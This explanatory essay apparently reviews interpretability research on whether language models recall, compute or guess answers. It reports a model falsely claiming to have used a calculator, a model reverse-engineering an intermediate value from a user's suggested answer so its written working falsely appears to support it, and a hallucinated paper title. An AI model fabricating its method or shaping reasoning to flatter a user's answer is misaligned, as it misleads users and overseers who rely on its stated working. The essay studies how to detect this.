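In one problem, the model needed the square root of 0.64. The graph showed that it calculated this from the square root of 64, as its written steps suggested. The model probably memorised that the square root of 64 is 8, so even this example of computation includes some recall.

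In another problem, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had no access to one, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

The third problem used the same cosine, but the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The rest of its working then led to the user's answer. Inhibiting the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the user suggested a different answer, the model's working changed to match. In the square root problem, the model got the right answer whatever the user suggested.

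The evidence that the model worked backwards is much stronger than the evidence that it made up a result. In the problem with the hint, the researchers found the steps and could change the outcome by interfering with them. In the problem without a hint, they found no calculation, but their method misses a lot. They point out that the model might have made an informed guess, because the cosine of a random number is most likely to be close to 1 or −1.

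Working backwards is also real computation. The model divided 4 by 5 correctly, so a detector that only checked whether the model had calculated something would approve the answer. The written working is misleading because it presents a number derived from the user's answer as independent support for that answer.

Someone without access to activations can show that the answer depended on the user's hint by changing the hint and seeing the answer change. The trace also reveals how the model got from the hint to the answer, including the division by 5, which its written steps did not show.

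### How far the traces reach

These cases come from the roughly one quarter of prompts where the graphs were informative, and Lindsey and colleagues chose the maths problems with a clear idea of what they might find. It would be harder to investigate an answer without knowing what was wrong with it.

Even a readable graph may not show whether the model reasoned. In one medical example, the model had to choose one further question about a patient with breathlessness and swollen ankles, and it asked about chest pain. This is a good question because it helps distinguish heart failure from a blocked artery. The graph contained features for both conditions, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was in each, or had simply linked chest pain with heart trouble. The graphs also can't show why the model attended to the hint in the cosine problem.

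Natural language autoencoders might be a quicker way to find such cases in current models, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got their first clue to why Claude Opus 4.6 disregarded the rigged code tool from a prose description. But these descriptions are often wrong about details. A good test would be to collect answers that experiments had already shown to be recalled, computed or guessed, and check whether the descriptions match.

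Most of the evidence on recall and guesswork comes from models released in 2024 or earlier. Cheang and colleagues used only short factual prompts and left long answers and models that reason at length for later work. A single sentence in a long answer may contain a recalled fact, a calculation and a guess, so one label for the whole answer would be of little use.

### One false answer at several levels

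The paper's list of authors is enough to show that the answer about Karpathy is false, and nothing inside the model can replace that check. A probe might flag the title as the model writes it, with almost no extra computation, but it wouldn't explain why.

The features show that Claude answered instead of refusing because Karpathy's name was familiar, which suppressed the refusal. They also suggest training the model to distinguish knowing who someone is from knowing what that person has written. Studying single neurons might locate the recognition more precisely. If Claude has a neuron for Karpathy, like the "entity cells" other researchers reported in Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing it should make the model respond as if his name were unfamiliar.

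The features don't show whether the model had learned the title of any paper he did write. In principle the weights contain the answer, but facts share so many weights that nobody can read one directly from them. Sampling many answers is more practical for now. If one of his real papers appeared among 30 samples, the model probably learned its title but failed to retrieve it. A better way of choosing between answers might then help. If none appeared, the model may never have learned one, and it would do better to decline to answer or search for a title.
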